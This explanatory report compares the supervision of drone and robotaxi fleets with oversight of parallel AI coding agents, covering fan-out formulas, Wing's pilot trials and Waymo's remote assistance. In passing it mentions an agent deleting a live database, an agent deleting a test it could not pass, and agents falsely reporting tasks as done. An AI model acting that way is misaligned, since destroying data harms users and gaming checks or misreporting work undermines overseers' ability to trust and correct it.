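# Supervising many AI agents at once: which lessons from vehicle and drone fleets apply

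## What fleet supervision is and how its limits are measured

In fleet supervision, one person, the supervisor, oversees several machines that otherwise run by themselves. The machines may be delivery drones, driverless taxis or, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. The supervisor sets goals, watches for trouble and steps in when a machine cannot go on alone, but does not steer. The number of machines one supervisor oversees at a time is called the span, and much of the research on fleet supervision is about how large the span can grow before the work, or its safety, suffers.

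Engineers have studied that question in robots and drones for more than twenty years. Software developers began to face it around 2025, when they started running several AI agents at once, each on its own task. Human attention is the scarce resource in both settings, but whether the older findings apply to AI agents depends on how each kind of unit fails, how it asks for help, how a person checks its work and how quickly someone can stop it.

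### Supervision by exception

A pilot who flies one drone by hand gives it continuous attention. Under supervisory control, software flies the drone while the person plans routes and changes goals, which frees attention for other vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite earlier simulations in which one operator handled from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending largely on how much the aircraft could do unaided.

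Large fleets depend on supervision by exception, in which the machines run alone and the person attends only to the few that need it. For example, when a drone loses its satellite signal, it raises an alert, and the supervisor opens its camera view, flies it to safety and returns to the overview.

As a fleet grows, people seem to intervene less by hand and rely more on alerts. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced pilots supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. With 5, they intervened more by hand, for instance to send a drone to a better surface. With 15, they mostly left the drones to the autopilot and reacted to alerts. One pilot instead planned ahead, placing his waypoints before take-off because he expected chaos otherwise.

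In a stricter variant, which Cummings and Mitchell call management by exception, the automation announces what it is about to do and does it unless the supervisor objects in time. In their simulated air-strike mission, the supervisor had 30 seconds to veto each weapon release. Silence counts as consent, so a supervisor who is looking at another aircraft approves the action without knowing it.

### Parallel coding agents

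Parallel agents are agents that work at the same time on separate tasks under one person. In software, the developer typically opens a session for each task, usually a terminal window or browser tab with its own conversation, and describes what the agent should do. The agent reads the code, edits files and runs tests while the developer starts another agent. It may pause for help, such as an answer to a question or permission to continue. When it finishes, it writes a short report of what it did and often opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main program.

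Each agent needs its own copy of the code, or the agents would overwrite each other's edits. Most teams keep their code in git, which records versions and lets work proceed on separate lines called branches. An ordinary working folder can hold only one branch at a time, so *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends giving each agent a "worktree", an extra folder with its own branch that shares the project's history. The coding assistant in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) automatically creates a new branch and worktree for every task, copies in any unfinished edits and leaves the developer's own folder alone.

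The copies eventually have to be merged. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent starts and directs other agents, called subagents. Each subagent submits its branch, and the manager tries to merge it into the main version. If two changes conflict, the subagent pulls the latest main version into its own worktree, resolves the conflict there and resubmits.

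The separation covers little besides code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* warns that parallel agents still share databases, network ports and outside services unless someone separates those too. One agent can therefore spoil another's test data without changing its code.

Overlapping agent work is already common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in 2,807 repositories and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. 40.2% of the repositories had at least one such overlap. These figures do not measure how many agents one person supervises, because a pull request can stay open for days after the agent has stopped, and two that overlap may belong to different people.

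### The fan-out formula

The standard estimate of the largest workable span comes from robotics. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a very simple hypothetical robot that travels in the compass direction its user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Averaged over many trips, the robot's effectiveness declines with the time since the user last paid attention to it. Its neglect time is how long its effectiveness takes to fall below a chosen acceptable minimum.

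The other quantity, interaction time, is how long the supervisor needs to understand a unit's situation and deal with it. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as commands. Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking, with very little typing. It also grows with the size of the fleet, partly because the supervisor has to work out a robot's situation again each time they switch to it.

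One robot takes up a fixed share of the supervisor's time, namely interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

A drone that can fly alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention takes up a tenth of the supervisor's time, so the formula gives (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 drones. The supervisor can attend to each drone in turn for one minute and return to the first just as its nine minutes run out.

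Fan-out would rise to 19 if either the drone could fly alone for 18 minutes or the supervisor needed only 30 seconds per visit. But these two times are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions might take more time than the extra autonomy saves. A developer who spends an hour on a specification so that an agent can work through the afternoon is making the same tradeoff.

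### Activity time, and a worked case from a drone study

A second version of the formula is easily confused with the first. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time directly by putting a simulated robot at a random spot, giving it a goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in real use. Videotapes showed that this was because users redirected robots before they reached a dead end and set short, cautious goals, since they did not trust the robots with obstacles.

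So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives the next command. Their version is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time equals neglect time plus any interaction time during which the robot keeps working. A car moves the whole time its driver is steering, so all of the interaction time counts and the two versions agree. A factory robot stands still while someone sets it up, so none of the interaction time counts and fan-out falls to neglect time divided by interaction time. In the drone example, fan-out is 10 if the drone keeps working while the supervisor interacts with it and 9 if it sits idle. The difference is never more than one, which hardly matters for a fleet of forty but is a large fraction when a supervisor handles only three. A coding agent that has stopped to wait for an answer is idle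 in the same way as the factory robot.

The equation did reasonably well in tests. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race to search mazes, with 18 simulated robots available to each person. People kept an average of 1.46 robots active with the simplest type and 5.11 with a type that planned its own way round obstacles. In emptier mazes, the average for the planning type rose to 9.09. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they computed it from the other two quantities in the equation and checked whether it stayed the same across robots with identical controls. It mostly did, except when people could barely keep one robot going.

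They also found that doubling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 1.21, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. Danjou describes the same effect from running a company with five to twenty AI agents. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou writes that agents working twice as fast come back for a decision twice as often.

Xu and colleagues used the activity-time version to choose their fleet sizes, and their calculation is unusually transparent. Three events required the pilot's attention.

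| Event | How often, per drone | Pilot's time |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after charging | once in 526 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Replanning a route | 0.4 times in 420 seconds | 50.9 seconds |
| Manual control after a fault | 0.4 times in 420 seconds | 38.1 seconds |

Together these add up to one event per drone every 263 seconds. The average event, weighted by frequency, takes 24.81 seconds, and 263 / 24.81 gives 10.6 drones. The 263 seconds run from one event to the next, so they include the interaction and leave the drone alone for about 238 seconds. With that as the neglect time, the original formula gives the same answer, since (238.19 + 24.81) / 24.81 is 10.6. Treating all 263 seconds as neglect time would make the result one drone too high.

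The handling times came from three trial sessions and the experimenters chose the fault rate, so the figure of 10.6 reflects their simulator as much as the pilots. Xu and colleagues call it an upper bound under reliable autonomy and regard 5 to 10 drones as the practical range.

Their results support the caution. Output per drone barely changed between 5 and 10 drones, from 39.6 inspection points to 38.2, then fell to 32.1 with 15. Some of that later fall may be unrelated to attention, because 15 drones at that rate cover about 480 of the 532 available points, leaving few to inspect. Pilots' awareness dropped earlier, while output per drone was still nearly steady. When the experimenters froze the simulation and asked about the drones' status, pilots scored 0.86 out of 1 with 5 drones and 0.63 with 10. Fan-out doesn't capture this loss of awareness because it is calculated only from times.

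### Why the formula overestimates

The ten-drone example assumes that the supervisor is busy every minute and that the drones need help in strict rotation. In practice, problems arrive in clumps. If three drones need help in the same minute, two have to wait, and a supervisor with no spare time never catches up. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit reduces the example's 10 drones to 7 and the FleetScape estimate to about 7.4, which is well within the range the pilots could manage.

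Queues are the smaller part of the trouble. A supervisor may simply not notice that a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here is the time a unit spends in the queue plus the time its problem goes unnoticed. When waiting time is zero, the formula reduces to the original. If the drone in the example waits an average of one minute for attention, fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5 (9 / 2 + 1).

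Cummings and Mitchell measured such waits by having 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a changing mission. Each person had one of four displays, from a plain table to a system that armed and fired automatically unless vetoed. Once a participant turned to a drone in trouble, dealing with it took 81.5 seconds on average. Waits in the queue averaged 35.0 seconds. When a participant didn't realise that a drone needed attention, the delay averaged 263.7 seconds, more than three times as long as dealing with the problem. Typical cases were a drone left circling because its supervisor had forgotten to send it on, and a drone that flew into a danger zone because nobody redirected it.

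Including these delays in the formula reduced predicted capacity in the busier scenario by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest with the most automated display, where few tasks were left to queue but people still overlooked things. The display that recommended schedule changes did badly because participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, as Cummings and Mitchell more or less concede. Failure to notice things caused the most delay in both the easy and the busy scenario, and this finding seems more reliable.

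In the dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (University of West Florida), Perkins (2025) argues that the term "neglect time" confuses how long a robot can work unaided with how the human chooses to distribute attention. The robot's ability sets the potential fan-out, which is an upper limit. The actual fan-out depends on how well the person's behaviour matches that ability.

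*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes a computer version of an escape room in which a player sends robots to fetch keys and open locks. In the first version, players estimated how long a robot would work alone each time they instructed it. They could not watch the robots continuously and saw only projected paths and countdown timers based on their own estimates. The software recorded how long each robot could keep going and how many were active each second. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, both predicted more robots than people managed. Players fell further short of their potential fan-out when their estimates differed more from the robots' actual abilities.

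The drone example shows that a supervisor wastes capacity by either underestimating or overestimating how long a drone can fly alone. Suppose the drone can fly alone for 9 minutes but a nervous supervisor checks it after 4. Each drone then takes one of every five minutes of the supervisor's time, so the span is 5. If the supervisor instead trusts the drone for 14 minutes, each drone is idle for five minutes of every fifteen, and only six or seven of ten drones are working at a time. Better autonomy doesn't help in either case until the supervisor's expectations match it. This matters for AI agents, whose abilities change with every new model and vary a good deal from task to task.

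Operators can supervise much larger numbers than these by commanding groups instead of individual machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports a military field test in which one operator controlled 174 air and ground robots, compared with eight to twelve in the earlier work it cites. A single order, such as to scan an area from above, directed many robots at once, while a separate engineer monitored the health of individual machines. Perkins finds that group commands let an operator handle more units but reduce the ability to see and direct each one. Group commands also require units that share a goal, whereas parallel coding agents usually have separate tasks that somebody must judge one by one.

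### What the formula takes for granted

The waiting-time extension and the split in neglect time both correct the formula but keep its underlying assumptions. Vehicles often meet those assumptions, at least roughly, but AI agents may not.

The original formula assumes that the supervisor always knows when a machine needs attention, so interaction begins the moment neglect time ends. Cummings and Mitchell relax this assumption, but a circling drone is still visible on the map. Olsen and Goodrich anticipated a harder case, in which a robot speeding toward its target may be heading into a dead end. Every measure of its current progress will look excellent until it has to turn round. A silent failure, which the machine does not signal, can stay hidden in this way. In a false success, the agent also reports that the task is done. Waiting time can then continue indefinitely, because checking the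 display again adds no information and only inspecting the work itself would reveal the fault.

Under the formula, one person can supervise many units only when each needs little attention compared with the time it runs alone. The attention times given so far, from 25 seconds to a minute and a half, come from tasks in which a person reroutes a vehicle or approves an action, and nobody in those studies had to read through what the drone had produced. For a coding agent, interaction time has to include review time, which is the time a person needs to judge whether finished work is acceptable. However capable it is, a unit that runs for nine minutes and then needs nine minutes of attention has a fan-out of 2.

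The last assumption is that a neglected unit gets worse slowly, or at least harmlessly. Many vehicles can put themselves into a safe stop, where waiting for a human does little damage. The drones in FleetScape, for example, hold position or fly home when something critical goes wrong. Danjou similarly observes that a stalled AI agent "waits politely" where a drone might fall out of the sky. But an agent that is still running, with access to a live database, can do damage while it is neglected. Olsen and Goodrich's declining curve is an average over many trips. On any single trip, the robot's effectiveness stays level and then drops to zero at the first tree. It falls no further because the robot stops, and the formula has no term for a unit that keeps going and destroys something.

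## Wing's delivery drones: a test of one pilot with a large fleet

The pilots in FleetScape already knew noticeably less about their drones with 10 in the air than with 5. At Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, one pilot can oversee several times as many, largely because each drone needs so little from the pilot. Software plans the routes, and the drones fly them and check their own condition. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes pilots sitting in an office and watching the weather, other air traffic and any alerts. They have no joystick or camera view. If a drone needs moving on its charging pad, a ground worker moves it, so the number of drones per pilot leaves out some of the people who keep the fleet running.

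In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), a team from Oregon State University and Wing, tested how far this arrangement can scale. Wing's own pilots used the company's delivery simulator with as many as 96 drones in flight.

### How the trials worked

Seven pilots took part, but wrong simulator settings spoiled one pilot's data, so the results cover six. They had been in the job for between one month and four and a half years. Each worked at two screens. One showed Wing's usual view of the drones and a text weather report. The other showed a mock chat channel and a map of crewed aircraft, based on the positions those aircraft broadcast. The simulation covered an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth, larger than the pilots' normal territory.

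Each pilot completed two 60-minute trials on the same day. The first had a target of 25 to 30 drones in flight, launching from 10 sites for three pilots and from 24 for the other three. The second had a target of 80 to 100 drones and used 24 sites for every pilot. Every trial had six ten-minute blocks. The first, third and fifth were quiet. The second included an encounter with one crewed aircraft, the fourth included encounters with two, and the sixth had bad weather.

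Wing's pilots have two main commands. They can pause operations, which stops further drones from leaving, or order a landing. The researchers left the landing command out of the test because pilots very rarely use it. They also designed the aircraft encounters so that the right response was to keep watching and let deliveries continue. The bad weather was therefore the only event in the hour that called for a pause.

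Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscle activity, and an algorithm turned these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload and scores below 20 as underload, meaning the pilot had too little to do. The pilots also rated their own workload twice in each block and answered three questions about the situation.

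### What the researchers found

| | 10 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, small fleet | 24 sites, large fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27.3 | 30.7 | 76.3 |
| Most drones in flight | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Workload score from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload score from pilots' ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

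Adams and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload when the number of drones rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the average score never came near overload. For some pilots, the large fleet was smaller than planned, averaging 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why. Workload was much the same in both weeks.

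The pilots' own ratings fell with the larger fleet. The lowest possible score is 14.3, because the lowest answer to each question is 1 out of 7. An average of 18.4 therefore means the pilots thought they had very little to do.

The researchers also predicted the workload with a standard modelling tool. By default, the tool adds the same amount of work for every extra drone. They thought this unrealistic, since people scan a crowded screen more efficiently than that, and used a curve that flattens as the fleet grows:

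workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)

Here n is the number of drones, a is the workload from watching one, and r, which Adams and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how quickly the workload grows. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises the result by 18%. With the encounters and the weather included, the model predicted 77.8 for the small fleets and 91.8 for the large one, both well into overload. The measured scores were little more than a third of the predicted ones and did not rise with fleet size. Adams and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the limits of the tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of job.

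They think the scores stayed flat because Wing's drones handle most events themselves, so the pilot's task is to watch the airspace, and the number of drones has little bearing on how hard that is. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, because the pilots gave the drones a smaller share of their attention when there were more of them. With the small fleets, 44% of the pilots' glances went to the map of crewed aircraft and 23% to Wing's own display. With the large fleet, the map's share rose to 54% and the display's fell to 19%.

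### How much weight the result can bear

A simulator study of six people is too weak to support Adams and colleagues' claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that larger fleets make pilots perform worse. The order of the trials is a particular problem because the large fleet always came second, when the pilots knew what to expect. Many of them said they had been unsure at the start, and the sensor scores were highest in the first ten minutes of each trial, when nothing unusual was happening. Practice could easily have hidden a modest increase in workload from the extra drones, and it is also the most likely reason the pilots' own ratings fell.

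The researchers had predicted that fleet size would make no difference, and a small study is more likely than a large one to miss a real difference. Still, when two crewed aircraft appeared, the larger fleet came with a small but statistically reliable rise in workload, mostly in the later minutes.

Wing was also closely involved in the study. It supplied the pilots, the simulator and the rooms, and its staff triggered the aircraft encounters. The researchers hoped that such data would inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator whose approval Wing needs. They acknowledge funding through a research award linked to NASA. Wing's involvement doesn't make the measurements wrong, but repeating the study without the company would be very useful.

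The high awareness scores also need careful interpretation, because none of the questions was about a particular drone. The pilots had to name the crewed aircraft that was behaving most erratically and say whether they expected to change the system's status, or expected its operation to change, in the next few minutes. The questions were the same every time. In a quiet block, a pilot could get full marks by naming any aircraft on the map and answering "no" twice. Xu and colleagues found that awareness fell, but they asked about the drones themselves, so the two results are compatible. Wing's pilots may well have known little about any one of their 76 drones, and for most of the hour they didn't need to.

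The pilots did much worse when the weather turned bad. In the first trial, about two minutes after the new report appeared, four of the six had neither paused operations nor said that they expected to. Three of them gave the wrong answer again three and a half minutes later. Most of the pilots knew roughly when a report was due, but the change in wind from 12 to 22 knots was easy to miss in a line of coded text. Wing's normal weather tools may make such a change more obvious, but the researchers could not use them because they show only real weather. The pilots did better in the second trial, although one of the four made a mistake again.

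Workload scores in that block averaged below 30, so overload does not explain the delay. The pilots didn't notice the event, and such lapses also accounted for the most lost time in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. A low workload score is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor will notice a critical event.

Every drone in the simulator also did what the display showed. The surprises came from outside the fleet, followed a schedule, and were the kinds pilots meet on an ordinary shift. No drone broke down or reported a false position or a delivery it had not made, so the test provides no evidence about silent failures.

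Adams and colleagues planned a second phase that would vary the size of the area, the density of drones in it and the variety of its terrain. These factors seem more likely to be what makes the job hard. No report of that phase appears to have come out yet.

### Why events matter more than drones

The trials kept the number of events the same while the fleet grew. Each hour contained three encounters with crewed aircraft and one change in the weather, whether the pilot had 30 drones or 90. A rough way to write the pilot's workload is

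minutes of work per hour = (drones × events per drone × minutes per event) + (shared events × minutes per event)

where both kinds of event are counted per hour. In Wing's trials, the first part was zero by design. All four events were shared, in the sense that they concerned the airspace or the whole fleet, and extra drones did not multiply them.

In FleetScape, almost all the work was in the first part. Each drone needed its pilot about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds. If Wing's 76 drones had needed help that often, a request would have arrived every three and a half seconds, enough to keep seven pilots constantly busy. The difference in how often the drones needed help explains most of the gap between 10 drones and 76, and it has little to do with how much the pilots could take in.

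As with drones, the number of AI agents one person can supervise may depend on how many events reach that person and what kind they are. The trials support only part of this lesson, because they cannot show that a real fleet could triple in size without producing more events. More drones over the same city will presumably meet more aircraft and have more faults.

Coding agents are harder to supervise in large numbers than Wing's drones because a person has to review their work. Ten agents that each finish a task every half hour produce 20 pieces of work an hour to review, before any of them has asked a question. That is five times the number of events that Wing's pilots faced with the large fleet, and most reviews would take longer than a glance at a map. Better agents may ask fewer questions, but the review load shrinks only if automated checks, such as tests, can accept some of the work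 without a person.

### What regulators allow

The number of drones that regulators allow per pilot varies widely. In Australia, one Wing pilot may oversee up to 50 drones in the air, according to Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed Wing the same number in the United States, but only from May to August 2025 and only in areas closed to outsiders, so it did not cover ordinary deliveries. Wing's *Meet the drones taking delivery to new heights* mentions approvals for one pilot to oversee "several drones" in its delivery service but gives no figure.

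Pilots in other operations supervise far fewer aircraft. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes a pilot at the delivery company Flytrex in Dallas who watches up to 10 drones at his busiest. He once had to bring a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off, so the pilot still has to deal with some events involving a single drone. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) covers up to three crop-spraying drones per pilot, each weighing more than 55 pounds. *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024), from the agricultural aviation association NAAA, notes that these drones must stay within the pilot's sight. For larger autonomous aircraft on instrument-flight routes, NASA and the air-taxi developer Wisk have so far simulated one operator with three aircraft, as Ryan (2026) reports in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator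 for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

The conditions in Wing's 50-drone waiver are more informative than the number of drones. The control station had to show each drone's position, battery and signal strength in real time, and alert the pilot to a lost link or degraded performance. It also had to trigger emergency actions automatically, such as flying home or holding position. Each drone needed an independent system for ending its flight safely, and a failure in one was not allowed to interfere with the others. These conditions mean the pilot doesn't have to handle many of the faults and can see the rest. A developer who runs 50 coding agents has no comparable safeguards unless someone builds them.

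The US is close to a general rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline of 7 December. In some circumstances, the proposed version would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Such aircraft might never appear on a map like the one Wing's pilots watched, so the rule would shift some of the duty to avoid a collision from the drone operator to the crewed aircraft's pilot.

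### One command for the whole fleet

A Wing pilot who sees a storm coming can stop further launches across a fleet of 76 drones with a single pause, while those already in the air finish their deliveries and return. FleetScape has a similar command that recalls every drone at once. The decision takes about as long for 90 drones as for 30, and the pilot doesn't need to know anything about any particular drone. This works because bad weather threatens all the drones in the same way and the same response is safe for all of them.

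Developers can easily copy the pause by starting no new tasks and letting the running agents finish. This would help when unreviewed work is piling up, but not when an agent is already doing damage. That agent needs an immediate stop, though stopping it halfway through a change to a database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish. The closest equivalent to an immediate stop in Wing's system is the order to land, which the trials left out.

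Coding agents on unrelated tasks share some causes of trouble. If a test server fails, a password expires or an update breaks a library that every project uses, the supervisor can pause all the agents with one decision, and one repair may get them all working again. But if one agent has misread what a customer wants and another has deleted a test that it could not pass, pausing both only gives the supervisor time, because each problem needs its own fix.

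## Waymo's robotaxis: cars that ask for help

Wing's pilots watch a whole fleet at once, while remote staff at Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet also owns, answer questions from one car at a time. When a driverless car encounters something its software cannot interpret, the car sends a question to a person in an office, who answers it and then takes the next question, usually from a different car. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo calls these workers agents, but this report calls them assistants to avoid confusion with AI agents.

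Much of what outsiders know about the job comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and the driverless-truck company Aurora. His office summarized the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The summary is openly critical of the industry, and the replies are the companies' own accounts, so neither is neutral.

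### From question to answer

Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes how its cars request help. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software contacts remote assistance, sometimes as an extra check when it could confidently continue alone. The system then finds a free assistant with the right certification. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether a car is clean or still occupied, while others require a path around an obstacle.

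The car stays in control while it waits. It keeps driving or stands still, depending on the situation, and its software keeps working on the question. According to Waymo, the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies. Advice arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the assistant needs to look and respond. The car can follow, delay or reject the advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After each request, the assistant returns to a pool to wait for the next one.

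Waymo's assistants do not drive the cars. At most, a specialist can use a tool to move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder at 2 mph, and as of February nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to Markey's office. Waymo also has a team of senior assistants, all in the United States, who deal with collisions, police and towing.

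Because each car sends its own request for help, this arrangement avoids the unnoticed problems that delayed Cummings and Mitchell's drones the most, and the assistant doesn't have to maintain an overview of the fleet. But it works only when the car's software recognises that something is wrong, because nobody in remote assistance is watching the car otherwise. The assistant also starts each case without context and has only a few seconds to make sense of an unfamiliar street.

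### When nobody answers

Aurora's trucks must stay safe even if they get no answer, whatever the reason (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars likewise look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection.

A truck parked beside a freeway has stopped safely, so a slow answer causes little more than a delay. Software agents often have no safe stop. For example, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database before anyone could step in.

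Waiting can cause problems even for cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may go and wait for the answer. In a filing with the state commission that regulates paid rides, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

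Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops had to do with the lights. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to fetch the car in the rest.

A pool of assistants handles questions well when they arrive at random, because a car has to wait only if every suitable assistant is busy, but it handles them badly when a single cause makes many cars send questions at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about traffic signals that have lost power, and it can now mark a whole area as being without power so that the cars there send fewer questions. Like Wing's pause command, marking an area replaces many separate answers with one decision.

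### Cars per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. But many of those cars are charging, being cleaned or parked, so the number on the road per assistant is lower.

Mileage gives a better estimate. Waymo's cars drove just over 4 million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles in an average hour. If a car in service averages 20 mph, including time at traffic lights, about 1,200 cars were driving at once, or 17 per assistant. The 20 mph is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

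| Assumed average speed | Cars driving at once | Cars per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 1,590 | 23 |
| 20 mph | 1,190 | 17 |
| 25 mph | 950 | 14 |

For each assistant on duty, Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles and gave about 34 rides an hour. These figures don't depend on an assumption about speed.

These are averages over day and night, and more cars are presumably out on a Friday evening than at four in the morning. The 70 assistants also include the senior team that handles collisions, so fewer than 70 people were answering ordinary questions. The figure of 17 is not a span in the usual sense, since no assistant is responsible for 17 particular cars. The February ratio may also be out of date, because the fleet has grown. Waymo's recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles.

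### The missing request rate

Comparing Waymo's seventeen cars per person with the 76 drones in Wing's trials means little without knowing how often the cars request help. Waymo's letter gives a rough handling time but no request rate, so fan-out cannot be calculated. According to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose their request rates.

Suppose each request takes ten seconds of an assistant's time. If every car asked for help once every four minutes, 17 cars would keep one assistant busy about 70% of the time. That is roughly the practical limit from the drone studies, so the assistant could take on almost no more cars. If every car asked only once an hour, the same 17 cars would take up less than 5% of the assistant's time, and fan-out would be 360. Either rate is compatible with a staff of 70, because Waymo also has to keep people ready for collisions and blackouts.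 The staffing figures therefore give a rough upper limit on the request rate, but not the number of cars one person could handle.

Waymo tracks its cars' requests for help by city and time of day to plan staffing, and it says the rate per mile has fallen materially as the software has improved. It treats the figures as trade secrets because they would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It also argues that the raw number of requests is not material, since the cars resolve most of them alone.

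The last argument isn't very convincing. It is a reason to publish both the number of requests that cars make and the number that still need an answer when the assistant responds. Both matter for staffing, because assistants still spend some attention on requests that the car resolves after they have opened them.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, a small stop sign that swings from the side of the bus. On an undivided road, oncoming drivers must stop too. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video evidence to describe what one Waymo did in that situation.

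At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had driven past, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same, but there was no crash.

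The request went as Waymo's letter describes, but the result was worse than if the car had stayed where it was. The car's software had already put it in a safe state by stopping, and a person's answer then caused it to move.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. Waymo designed its cars to refuse a path that is unsafe given the conditions around the car. The wording of this safeguard suggests that it may not have helped in Austin, where the assistant answered a factual question instead of proposing a path. The car's own software had not settled that question, so the car probably had little basis for overruling the answer. A check for obstacles would not have helped either, because the lane was clear enough to drive through at that moment, even though the manoeuvre was illegal and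 risky.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office suggests the assistant may have had no US driving licence or may have seen outdated pictures. A slow connection seems an unlikely cause, since data typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way between Waymo's cars and its US centres. The assistant may have seen four cars drive past the bus and concluded that the bus's signals were off, but this is only a guess.

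Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and handling time, and it withdraws their certification after a mistake until they have retrained. Those rules address individual performance but do little about a design in which one wrong answer can release a stopped car. The mistaken "no" sent the empty car past children boarding a bus, while a mistaken "yes" would have delayed it by perhaps a minute, so Waymo could reasonably require a second opinion before a car that has stopped for a school bus moves again. Coding agents have a similar weakness when people approve their permission prompts without reading them.

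### School buses and cars that had no doubts

Other Waymos passed stopped buses because of a fault in their own software. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into a car in Georgia that had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it. The car crossed in front of the bus, close to pupils getting off, and continued down the other side of the bus past the stop arm.

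Waymo's later recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. Waymo's cars are programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road. The software had reached a definite conclusion, so it presumably had no reason to ask an assistant for help.

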